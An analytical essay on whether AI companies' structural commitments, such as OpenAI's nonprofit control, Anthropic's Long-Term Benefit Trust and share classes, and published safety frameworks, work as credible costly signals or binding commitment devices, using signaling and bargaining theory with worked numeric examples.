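# Structural commitments by AI firms as credible signals: which are costly enough, which have lasted, and what their weakening shows

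## Why AI firms make structural commitments and what outsiders cannot see

A structural commitment is a promise that a company builds into its ownership, charter, board or published rules. Several of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems have made such promises, nearly always about what they will do when safety or the public good conflicts with profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls its business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of its directors. Elon Musk's xAI began with a charter that committed it to a public benefit as well as profit, but the company later dropped that commitment.

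The firms offer these arrangements as reasons to trust them. A structure can justify trust by showing outsiders what kind of firm they are dealing with, or by limiting what the firm can do later, whatever its character. It can do either without the other. For example, a company that accepts a safety veto only because a regulator insists on one has limited its later choices but shown very little about its own wishes.

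### The information problem

Outsiders would like to know roughly how much profit an AI firm would give up for safety. We can call a firm committed if it would give up a lot. An audit can't measure this amount, because it depends on choices that the firm mostly hasn't faced yet. Two firms could both employ safety researchers, publish test results and release a new model every few months. If tests found a serious danger in a model worth $10 billion a year, one firm would shelve it and the other would release it anyway. Their records would look the same until such a model came along.

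Anthropic wrote in its 2023 account of its trust that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions, and that it expected the trust to matter mainly in extreme events. If so, years of good behavior in ordinary conditions are weak evidence of how a firm would act when the two do conflict. Those rare decisions would be much better evidence, but firms make them in private, and the public doesn't learn that managers pushed through a release over an objection unless someone discloses it.

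Firms also have legitimate reasons to withhold evidence. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that disclosing the information needed to show that a developer is not a danger to others may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. He would count such signaling as successful only if outsiders had high confidence that a developer's statements about risk were complete and accurate, and that they would detect any later turn toward harmful plans early enough for others to act.

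That last condition is the hardest, because a firm's willingness to lose money can change. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a reading of the company's stock-market filing, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company with bills that large may be unable to afford a sacrifice its founders sincerely meant to make, and the founders, like outsiders, may not know this in advance.

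Mission statements do not help outsiders tell AI firms apart. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares three of them. Google DeepMind's mission is to build AI responsibly "to benefit humanity", OpenAI declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, and Anthropic's charter refers to "the long-term benefit of humanity". Yet Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation, with none of the special ownership arrangements of the other two. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because a firm can make them just as easily whether or not they are true.

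Lévesque goes further and concludes that all three companies end up resolving any tension in favor of financial interest. Similar slogans are not enough to support this claim about conduct. The only way to test it is to examine what happened to each promise when keeping it became expensive.

### Who needs to know, and what they do with the answer

How much regulators leave to a firm's own judgment depends on how much they trust it. When OpenAI wanted to reorganize its business in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because state attorneys general oversee nonprofits. They allowed the plan on conditions. According to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, these included a nonprofit that still appoints the company's board and a safety committee that can veto the release of a model. Officials who fully trusted OpenAI's intentions would have had less reason to ask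 for either.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many people joined the company because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asked them to tell the firms they had turned down why. Those firms, he reports, then became much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect among customers. If he is right, a reputation for caution is worth a lot of money, and firms that aren't committed to caution have reason to want one too. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. Outsiders can confirm that a deal fell through or a launch slipped, but they can't easily estimate how much the company gave up, because they would need to know what it would have earned otherwise.

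Investors also want to know whether a firm would give up large profits, because such a firm is, other things equal, worth less to them. Some act on this directly. *The OpenAI Governance Transition* recounts that part of a $40 billion investment in OpenAI by the Japanese group SoftBank in April 2025 depended on OpenAI changing its structure. Many more investors are about to have this interest. OpenAI took its first step toward a stock-market listing in June, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported, and Anthropic filed publicly for its own in October.

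A firm has reason to sound more willing to lose money when it talks to recruits than when it talks to shareholders. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing downplays the company's readiness to make real sacrifices for safety. That is one commentator's reading, but the incentive is clear enough that neither the essay nor the prospectus is a neutral source on how much the company would sacrifice.

Rival firms are also an audience for these commitments. Brundage argues that developers cut corners partly for fear that others are doing so, and that a company can play it safe more easily when it knows its competitors do. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pressure, in which each company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so all of them move faster than any of them thinks wise. A believable promise from one firm would ease that pressure a little.

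The public has the most at stake and the fewest ways to act, and Anthropic bases the case for its trust on this. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but people who are only affected by its products have no contract with it, so they cannot charge for the risks they bear. They have to rely on politics and on organizations that watch companies on their behalf. The *November update* from the campaign Not For Private Gain lists five indicators for judging whether OpenAI is using its new structure in earnest. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Catherine Bracy (2026) and Orson Aguilar, writing for a coalition of more than 50 organizations, asked the US securities regulator to delay OpenAI's listing, or attach conditions to it, until the company fully discloses its governance risks.

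### The corporate machinery

An American company's charter, also called its certificate of incorporation, is the founding document it files with a state. It sets out the company's purpose, the kinds of shares that exist and the rights each kind carries. The board of directors oversees the company and appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Shareholders normally elect the directors, can remove them, and are the only people who can sue them for failing in their duties. As Anthropic explained in 2023, all the main mechanisms of accountability therefore push directors toward the shareholders' financial interests, whatever the directors personally believe.

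An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote. The company's charter can separate the two, and most of the structural devices AI firms use depend on that separation. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock. Class A, the one on sale, carries one vote per share. Class N has the same economic rights but no votes except where the law requires them. Amazon and Google are among the holders of Class N, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

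Two other classes have one share each and no claim on profits. The Class F share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is run by independent trustees, and elects a majority of the board. Employees get a fifth class, E, which votes only on limited matters. Someone who bought every Class A share would own a large part of Anthropic's profits but would still lose every contested vote to the founders.

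OpenAI uses the same separation with a nonprofit on top. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors answer for its stated purpose. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, owned 26% of the business when the 2025 reorganization closed, but its control does not come from that stake. As OpenAI's *Our structure* explains, the Foundation has special voting rights that let it appoint every director of the company and replace them at any time. Bracy and Aguilar note that it could sell its whole economic stake and keep control of the board. (The special share behind this is also called Class N, which invites confusion: at OpenAI the letter marks the controlling share, and at Anthropic the voteless ones.)

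Both companies are now public benefit corporations, or PBCs. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, a public purpose stated in its charter, and the interests of people affected by its conduct. This requirement is loose, and Anthropic itself wrote that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public. jeanne-s (2026), a plain-language guide to the governance of both firms, adds that only shareholders with a sizeable holding can sue to enforce the purpose, and that these shareholders have the most to lose if the suit succeeds.

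Ordinary decisions pass with more than 50% of the votes, but a charter can require a supermajority of two thirds or more for changes its drafters wanted to make difficult. A commitment protected this way can survive even if most shareholders vote to remove it. Under a failsafe in Anthropic's trust, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent.

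### What counts as a structural commitment

A structural commitment fixes in advance either who decides or what rule they must follow. Outsiders can look it up, and the firm can't change it without a visible step, such as a vote, an amended filing or a new published version. Three other things resemble a structural commitment.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had made public. The average score was 53%. The average for protecting model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up an AI system, was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero could mean that a company did nothing or that it kept its precautions private, and the commitments included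 no monitoring that could show which. The scores therefore reflect how little outsiders can find out at least as much as they reflect broken promises.

A product policy governs what an AI system does, while a structural commitment concerns who has the power to correct it or shut it down. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, for example, includes a rule that its models must never resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of the rule but observe that it doesn't specify who has that power and decides to use it.

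A legal duty binds a firm whether or not it made any promise, but a firm can choose to take on a duty. For example, a company can choose to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). Delaware law then requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public benefit. In this case, becoming a PBC is the commitment, and the law is part of what makes it hard to go back on.

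Safety frameworks are among the weaker structural commitments. They are a firm's published rules on which safeguards it will have in place before its models reach given capabilities. No share or charter clause backs them, and Anthropic describes its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects to voluntary commitments in general because the laboratories write them, define the risks they cover and choose the tests, all of which is true of safety frameworks. They still count as structural commitments because they state specific rules in advance and outsiders can see when the rules change. Anthropic, for example, posts recent versions with a marked-up comparison to the previous one.

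Outsiders may also be unable to see how a structure works even when it exists on paper. For some time after Anthropic announced its trust, they could not read the terms, and AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that they could not tell whether shareholders were able to overrule it. The 2026 filing has since made the share classes public. But even a fully published power may never have been used, and Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority is only a claim if nobody has exercised or tested it.

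The table lists the main commitments and their status in December 2026. The return cap limited what OpenAI's investors could earn, at first to 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would receive anything above the cap.

| Firm | Device | Adopted | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Control by a nonprofit | 2015 | In force, through special voting rights |
| OpenAI | Cap on investors' returns | 2019 | Removed in October 2025 |
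| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2023 | In force, with power to elect a board majority |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 2023 | In force, much revised (version 3.4) |
| xAI | Benefit charter | 2023 | Dropped in 2024 |

The 2015 date is when OpenAI was founded, but its nonprofit had no for-profit arm to control until 2019. xAI has since merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and it changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

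## When a cost makes a signal credible

An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, just as a regulator can't see how much profit an AI firm would give up for safety. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows that an employer can learn about productivity from a diploma even if schooling teaches nothing useful for the job, but only if schooling costs less productive applicants more, counting time and effort as well as money.

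### The separating condition

Spence's example has two groups of workers. Each worker in the first is worth 1 to an employer, and each in the second is worth 2. A unit of education costs a worker in the first group 1 and a worker in the second 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has at least a required amount of education, y*, and pay 1 to everyone else. Nobody gains by stopping partway or going past the requirement, so each worker gets either no education or exactly y*.

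Any worker earns 1 without schooling. With the required schooling y*, a less productive worker nets 2 − y*, and so stays out if y* is above 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − y*/2, and so studies if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups completely. The employers' assumption about diplomas is then true, and they have no reason to change it.

The same reasoning works for firms. Let B stand for what a firm gains if outsiders trust it, through lighter regulation, for example, or easier hiring. Let c(committed) and c(uncommitted) stand for what a given structure costs each type of firm. The structure separates the two types only if

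c(committed) ≤ B ≤ c(uncommitted).

The left half makes adoption worthwhile for a committed firm, and the right half makes imitation a losing move for an uncommitted one.

Suppose that being seen as committed is worth B = 10 to a firm. The structure is a group of trustees who can stop a release, and it costs a committed firm 4 and an uncommitted firm 15. The costs differ because the committed firm would have stopped most of those releases anyway, while the uncommitted firm loses profits it meant to take. Adopting the structure would leave the committed firm with a net gain of 6 and the uncommitted firm with a net loss of 5. Only the committed firm adopts it, so outsiders who see the structure know the firm is committed.

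The structure is informative because it costs the two types different amounts. If it cost both types 12, neither would adopt it at a B of 10 and both would at a B of 15, so outsiders would learn nothing in either case. A $1 billion gift to a university is expensive, but it would cost a sincere AI firm and an insincere one the same amount.

The condition can also fail because a signal costs too much for even a committed firm to send. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, warns that expensive signals might be incompatible with competitive success. There may also be no signal available at a suitable cost. Spence imagined education that came only in amounts of one unit or three. One unit would cost too little to deter the less productive workers, and three would cost the more productive ones more than they gained.

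Becoming a public benefit corporation costs an AI firm little, because the duty it brings is so loose. Nonprofit control can cost more because it can put off investors, as OpenAI found with SoftBank. Trustees and special shares are useful partly because their cost can fall between the two.

### When trust becomes more valuable

If B rises to 20 while the costs stay at 4 and 15, the committed firm gains 16 by adopting the structure and the uncommitted firm gains 5. Both adopt it, so adoption no longer shows which firm is committed. Economists call this outcome pooling.

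Outsiders who notice this will stop giving every adopter full trust. Suppose half of all firms are committed. If every firm adopted the structure, only half of adopters would be committed, and outsiders might give each adopter half as much trust, worth 10. That is less than the uncommitted firm's cost of 15, so some uncommitted firms would drop out until only a third of them adopted. Three in four adopters would then be committed, adoption would bring in 15, and an uncommitted firm would just break even. So at a B of 20, the structure would still be some evidence to alert outsiders, though no longer proof. At a B of 30 or more, every firm adopts, and the structure is no longer evidence even to alert outsiders.

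In Spence's model, employers see how productive people are after hiring them and revise their beliefs, so they notice when a signal no longer distinguishes more productive workers from less productive ones. Outsiders rarely get this feedback from AI firms, so they could go on trusting a structure long after it had stopped distinguishing trustworthy firms from others.

Pooling can also be stable when everyone understands it. In one of Spence's cases, employers treat anyone without a diploma as unproductive, so all the workers get one. Employers learn nothing from the diploma, but no worker would gain by going without one. Published safety frameworks could end up like this, with every large developer having one because not having one would look bad.

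AI firms are especially exposed to a rise in B, the value of the goodwill a commitment earns, because many of them made their commitments when they were small. A structure that would deter an impostor from seeking goodwill worth $1 billion may not deter one seeking goodwill worth $100 billion. Adopting the structure early is still evidence that the firm would give up what was at stake then, but it doesn't show whether the firm would give up a hundred times as much. If the founders foresaw the growth, they would have counted the larger B from the start, and the structure may never have distinguished sincere firms from impostors.

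Some costs grow with the firm. A cap on investors' returns costs almost nothing while huge profits are very unlikely, but a great deal once they are likely. Agreeing to such a commitment early is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than keeping it later.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe an extreme version of this problem, in which the United States tries to convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. Sums that look large today might seem trivial after AI had greatly enlarged the economy, so an aggressive government could accept the cost, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word. They call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the government was sincere when it sent the signal but its intentions or officials later changed.

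Firms face both problems, since they also change leaders and expect to become much richer. The comparison is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because courts and regulators can still punish a firm that breaks a promise, while a dominant state may have no authority above it that can do so.

The cost of imitation can also fall while B stays the same. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people who signal their ability through the quality of something they produce. The signal separates them only if producing it costs the less able at least as much as they would gain by passing for the more able. AI assistance can reduce costs more for the less able than for the more able, which makes pooling possible again. The same can happen with safety frameworks, since a firm writing its first one today can borrow most of the text from other firms' published frameworks.

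### Promises that cost nothing

If a statement costs both types nothing, the separating condition can't hold for any positive B. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes two extremes of communication. In cheap talk, outsiders can't verify the sender's claims, and the sender can lie at no direct cost. In verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold information but can't lie. A mission statement is close to cheap talk, and a test result confirmed by an outside auditor is close to verifiable disclosure.

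Cheap talk can still sometimes inform people. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on it, and found that the sender will report only a range containing the truth. Suppose a firm knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and a regulator wants to set restrictions that match the danger. The firm wants them 0.1 lighter. The regulator can't rely on exact figures, because the firm would understate the danger.

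The firm can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If it says "below", the regulator sets restrictions at 0.35, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", the regulator sets them at 0.85. A firm whose model is exactly at 0.7 would like 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Firms on either side of 0.7 prefer the restrictions they get by telling the truth. If the firm wanted restrictions at least 0.25 lighter than the regulator did, it could credibly convey nothing.

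Cheap talk therefore reveals more when the two sides' interests are more closely aligned. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes explain that full revelation is possible when interests coincide, while a sender whose interests are directly opposed to the receiver's reveals nothing. Statements about a firm's commitment to safety are close to the second case. Every firm wants outsiders to think it is committed, so an uncommitted firm would choose the same words as a committed one. Rosenstock likewise concludes that explicit ethical commitments cannot signal ethical intent on their own. She adds that a signal can mislead without anyone meaning to deceive, so a company may well believe the principles it publishes and still not act on them.

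*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models competing AI developers and includes an impostor strategy. Impostors promise to act safely but never do, in order to exploit cautious developers who deal only with others that have made the promise. The model allows sanctions against developers who break a promise but not against those who never made one, so a promise is costly only to those who break it.

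### Four kinds of cost

A penalty for breaking a promise is one of several ways to attach a cost to the promise. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts these ways into four kinds, based on whether the signaler bears the cost now or later and whether the size of the cost depends on the signaler keeping its word. CSET, a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI in a 2023 brief, *Decoding Intentions*. The examples in the table are based on that brief.

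| Kind of cost | When the signaler pays | Effect of keeping the promise | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At the start | None | Building large facilities for testing models |
| Tying hands | Later | The signaler pays nothing | Publicly committing to test and evaluate models |
| Installment cost | Later, often over years | None | Running tools that account for how data centers use AI chips |
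| Reducible cost | At the start | The signaler recovers some or all of the cost | Investing in AI models that people can interpret |

The fourth and least familiar kind is a cost that a developer may recover by keeping its promise. For example, a developer that spends heavily on interpretable models may earn the money back by selling them to hospitals or banks that need to check an AI's reasoning. If it abandons the approach, it loses the money.

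Quek points out that a signaler may stop paying installment costs. A firm that announces ten years of funding for safety tests can end the program in the second year unless something else, such as a contract, holds it to the plan. CSET's example from the industry is Anthropic, which gave up revenue by holding back its chatbot Claude until a rival had released a similar product. The lost revenue was an installment cost during the delay and is now a sunk cost, since Anthropic can't get it back.

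The distinction between sinking costs and tying hands is older than the other two. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) used it to explain how leaders convince other states that their threats are serious. A leader can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, or tie their own hands by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

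A sunk cost is lost whatever the signaler does later, while a leader who follows through on a public threat incurs no penalty for having made it. In terms of the separating condition, tying hands brings c(committed) down toward zero but can still leave c(uncommitted) high. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a firm will be able to make a fortune by breaking its promise, and that breaking it would cost the firm 50. A firm that plans to break the promise if that happens has an expected cost of 15, the figure in the worked example. If the penalty were larger than the fortune, even an uncommitted firm would keep its promise, so the structure would restrain both types of firm.

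States that tie their hands face a greater risk of war, and firms that do so also face a risk. A firm that has committed itself to a safety rule may find that the rule no longer makes sense, and it must then either follow a bad rule or accept a penalty for a reasonable change.

Sunk costs have a further weakness as signals from AI firms. A testing facility costs a committed firm and an uncommitted one the same amount, so the spending separates them only if the committed firm gains more from it. In an international crisis, a state that cares more about a territory gains more when its rival backs down, so it will spend more to make that happen. An uncommitted AI firm, by contrast, probably gains at least as much as a committed one from the light regulation that trust brings, because it would use the freedom to do things the committed firm would refuse to do. If so, spending on a facility separates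 the two only to the extent that a committed firm wants the facility for its own sake.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a confusion between commitment (tying hands) and signaling (sinking costs). The distinction is less clear for AI firms, because tying hands limits what a firm can do and also appeals most to firms that expect to keep their word.

Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that a state pays for mobilizing troops regardless of the outcome, and that mobilizing also raises its chance of winning a war. In his model, bluffing becomes possible. Most structural commitments by AI firms are mixed in a similar way. Setting up a trust takes legal work and bargaining with investors at the start, and then limits the firm for years. Fearon's result that nobody bluffs covers signals that have only one of these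 two kinds of effect, so it can't rule out a bluff by a firm that has set up a trust.

Quek also tested how people react to the four kinds of cost. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a short scenario in which one country threatens another with war over territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat. For sunk costs the average ratings were 3.42 at no cost, 2.99 at low cost and 4.27 at high cost. Tying hands and installment costs followed the same pattern, with low-cost signals no more believable than no-cost ones. For installment costs even the high-cost signal was not reliably more believable than the no-cost one. Ratings rose steadily only for reducible costs, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

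These results should make firms doubt that a token sacrifice will impress anyone. Quek connects them to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. But they come from members of the public rating an imaginary war threat, and they measure what people believe, not whether they are right. The wording also mattered a great deal. The average rating for a threat with no cost ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four experiments, a wider spread than the effect of a high cost in three of them. Comparisons between kinds of cost are therefore shaky.

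### Who pays, who can afford it and who profits

The separating condition treats a firm as a single person who decides and pays, but founders or directors choose the structure, and investors often stand to lose money by it. If the people who decide lose nothing, their decision does not show how much they would give up.

Investors can pass the cost of a safety veto back to the founders by demanding a larger share of the firm. Suppose that after raising 20 from investors, a firm would be worth 100 without the veto and 90 with it. The investors want shares worth 20 in either case. Without the veto, they need 20% of the firm, which leaves the founders with shares worth 80. With it, they need about 22%, which leaves the founders with 70, so the founders bear the entire loss of 10.

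This works only for investors who buy after the firm has adopted the veto, and only if they expect the veto to last. If they think the firm will drop it as soon as it becomes expensive, they pay the full price and nobody bears any cost. A high share price could then mean that investors don't take the commitment seriously or that they think it is good for business, and outsiders can't tell which from the price alone.

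Founders also care about power, and on that point the objection is strong against some structures. Anthropic's Class F share, which secures the founders' majority of the vote, limits investors but takes nothing from the founders, so it is not evidence that they would give up profit. The Class T share, by contrast, gives the trustees power that the founders would presumably have liked to keep.

Wealth can distort the signal as well. Spence noted that the cost of a signal can track one kind of ability and not another, and the cost of a safety program may track a firm's wealth more closely than its commitment. A testing program might cost a small committed firm 12, because the money would come out of its next model, but cost a huge uncommitted firm only 6. If B is 10, the huge firm adopts the program and the small one doesn't. Outsiders who assume that only committed firms pay for testing would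 be wrong about both firms.

It helps to compare firms of similar size and to measure spending as a share of what a firm could afford. Tying hands helps more, because what a firm pays then depends on its conduct. But a rich firm can also easily afford a fixed fine, so the power shift problem recurs. A penalty that takes away control of the company, or a share of its profits, remains significant as the firm grows.

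A safety commitment can be credible even if it is also good business. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post from 2026, argues that "responsible AI company" was always a market position and never a moral one. In the worked example, though, the committed firm comes out 6 ahead, and the signal works because an uncommitted firm would lose by copying it. B includes gains from hiring and reputation. If those gains raise B from 10 to 16 for both types, an uncommitted firm profits from imitation and the structure stops separating them. But if recruits who care about safety would leave after the first broken promise, an uncommitted firm might get only 2 of the extra 6. Its total benefit would then be 12 against a cost of 15, so it still wouldn't make the commitment.

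So the strength of this objection depends on whether staff and customers would notice a breach and act on it. Spence wrote that if education were too productive relative to its cost, everyone would invest heavily in it and it might no longer work as a signal. Amodei may be describing a similar case when he says that rivals took an interest in responsible practices after losing recruits over them. If the rivals adopt such a practice, that is good for safety, but outsiders can no longer use it to tell the firms apart.

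## What it costs to take a commitment back

A practice that no longer distinguishes firms, and so no longer signals what each one already wants, may still restrain all of them as a commitment device. A commitment device changes what a firm will want to do later, usually by penalizing a broken promise.

### Binding without informing

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away instead. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The bet changes what the buyer will do without revealing anything about what the house is worth to him, so it works even if the seller already knows exactly how much he values it.

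Schelling was mostly interested in how one side gains an advantage over the other. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to companies that want to do business together, and compared the assets they put at risk to hostages. A supplier that has to build special equipment for one customer, for example, will offer a lower price if the customer stands to lose something by canceling. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, argued that a company's willingness to offer such a hostage can show what kind of partner it is before the deal, and that the fear of losing the hostage keeps the company to its word afterward.

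Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives an example in which a commitment can bind someone without signalling anything about them. An employer is deciding whether to train a new employee, who might then leave for a better job. The employee could sign a contract to repay the training costs on leaving early, or could buy a house near the office. Either would make leaving more expensive, but buying the house is also a signal, because it weakens the employee's bargaining position with other employers, which matters only to someone who has or expects another offer. If the employer requires everyone to sign the repayment contract, signing it doesn't show which employees are likely to leave.

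Some commitments, however, do little to constrain those who make them. Martin describes research by the political scientist Jana von Stein on a clause in the International Monetary Fund's treaty in which states promise to avoid certain restrictions on payments and currencies. Von Stein found that the clause screened out states that would have struggled to comply, but had little effect on the behavior of those that signed. An AI firm that publishes safety rules it would follow anyway is in much the same position as the states that signed.

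### The condition for a promise to hold

A firm keeps a promise if it would lose more by changing or breaking it than it would gain. Raub derives the same condition for hostages. A hostage has to be worth more to the person who gives it than the extra profit from betraying the other side.

Suppose an AI firm has promised not to release its most capable models without outside testing. To release one untested, it would have to change its rules, which would cost it 2 in votes, legal work and bargaining. There is an 80% chance that outsiders would notice what the new rules allow, and the firm would then lose 5 in reputation. The cost of backing out is therefore

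0.8 × 5 + 2 = 6.

The firm keeps its promise to run the tests if skipping them would bring in 4, but breaks it if skipping them would bring in 20. The firm's character and promise are the same in both cases, and only the gain differs.

The cost of backing out can also fall while the gain from doing so stays the same. If the chance that outsiders notice drops from 80% to 25%, the cost drops to 3.25, which is less than the gain of 4, so the promise no longer holds. The reputational loss of 5 can also shrink. Schelling argued that many agreements hold only because each side values the future dealings it would lose more than the quick gain from cheating. A firm that no longer needs much goodwill from recruits or regulators has less to lose by disappointing them.

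The same commitment device can be enough for a committed firm but not for an uncommitted one. A committed firm weighs the extra profit from skipping the tests against the danger to the public, so it might value the chance to skip them at 4, while an uncommitted firm values it at 10. If breaking the promise costs 6, only the committed firm will keep it. Martin calls this a weak commitment. If the promise costs nothing to make, both types will make it, and outsiders will be able to tell them apart only when one of them breaks it. Martin thinks most international institutions work this way, and cites a finding that allies fail to honor their commitments in about 25% of wars.

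A commitment that has lasted is therefore proven only up to the largest temptation the firm has faced to break it. If a firm has kept a promise through temptations of 1, 3 and 4, its record would be the same whether it stood to lose 6 or 600 by backing out. The promise's age matters much less than what the firm could have gained by breaking it.

### Five questions to ask about any device

The parts of this calculation suggest five questions about any structural commitment:

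1. Who can change it, and by what vote?
2. Can outsiders see a breach?
3. Who can go to court over it?
4. Who bears the cost?
5. What happens when the temptation is greatest?

A demanding vote makes a rule hard to change only if the voters are hard to win over. Schelling points out that the seller in the house example could offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. The third person might well accept, because otherwise the buyer will pay $16,000 and the third person will collect nothing. Bets with many people would be harder to cancel, since the seller would have to deal with all of them. Similarly, a firm could probably get consent more easily from two large investors than from thousands of small ones.

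Mission guardians own no shares, so shareholder profits won't sway them directly. But Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that formal control isn't the only source of influence, because investors and business partners may control the money, computing power or expertise that a startup needs. Even guardians who care only about the public might give way if the firm would otherwise fail. An assessment of who can change a commitment should therefore include those who can put pressure on the people with the votes.

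A firm can pledge its reputation only if outsiders can find out both what it promised and what it did. In an example Schelling gives from 1950, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan promised more postwar aid to European countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it hadn't settled how much each country would have received otherwise, so nobody could check whether it had added or subtracted anything. An AI firm that promises to put safety ahead of speed has the same problem, because nobody knows how fast it would have gone without the promise. A promise to publish a test report before each release is narrower, but outsiders can check it.

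Firms can also weaken a promise in steps too small to attract notice. Schelling observed that someone who faces a threat can advance little by little, so that no single step seems to justify the punishment. He suggests attaching a small penalty to each step. To notice such gradual weakening, outsiders would need to compare a firm's current rules with the original ones as well as with the previous version.

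Schelling remarks that companies have a "right" to be sued, which benefits them because nobody would lend to a company that couldn't be sued. A promise that nobody can enforce in court depends on reputation alone. A public benefit corporation's commitment to its purpose comes close to this, since only shareholders with sizeable holdings can sue over it. Weiss argues that directors need little legal protection from investors who want more profit, because people in Silicon Valley worry about their reputations and so rarely sue the directors of startups backed by venture capital. The same reluctance would presumably discourage investors from suing on behalf of the mission.

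The penalty for breaking a commitment should fall on the people who decide whether to break it, or it won't influence them. Those who decide whether to enforce the commitment should lose as little as possible by doing so. Schelling suggests giving the enforcement decision to an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who doesn't bear the resulting losses. Trustees without shares come close to this, since they lose no money when a release is delayed.

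Who receives the penalty also matters. Williamson warns that someone holding a hostage they value may contrive a breach to keep it. He advises a king who loves his two daughters equally to hand over the one the captor would less like to keep. A fine on an AI firm should therefore hurt the firm without enriching whoever judges whether it broke its promise.

A fixed fine is weakest when the firm is most tempted to break its commitment, while a forfeit of 10% of the firm's value rises from 10 to 1,000 as that value grows from 100 to 10,000. Reputation may be even less reliable than a fine, because investors who stand to gain from a breach might reward the firm for it.

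When no penalty is large enough, the remaining option is to make a breach impossible. Schelling's example is two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes and destroy whatever makes it useful. Patell and Guest call measures of this kind foreclosure guarantees and find them very hard to arrange for AI. Outsiders would have to confirm that known systems lack the dangerous abilities and that no secret system has them.

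### Rigid promises and written rules for revision

All this seems to favor promises that are as rigid as possible, and Schelling gives a strong reason for rigidity. If the limits that trigger a punishment are vague, both sides will want to avoid the punishment when the time comes, and both will know this in advance. A rule that a firm must stop work if its safeguards are "inadequate" has this problem. The firm would lose money by stopping, and a government that wants its AI industry to succeed might also prefer to call the safeguards adequate.

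But AI firms make promises about models that don't exist yet, and some will turn out to be mistaken. Anthropic makes a version of this argument about its own safety framework. A test that seems sensible today may measure the wrong danger in two years, and a firm that still had to pass it would delay useful products without making anyone safer. Weiss argues that unusual structures can also drive away the investors and skilled staff that responsible development needs.

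Heavy penalties can deter sincere firms too. Raub shows that people limit the value of the hostage they will offer if they can lose it through bad luck as well as bad faith. In the earlier example, a committed firm came out 6 ahead by adopting the structure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that outsiders will wrongly conclude that the firm broke its promise. With a penalty of 20, the expected loss is 2, so the firm still adopts the structure. If the penalty is above 60, the expected loss is more than 6, and even the committed firm refuses.

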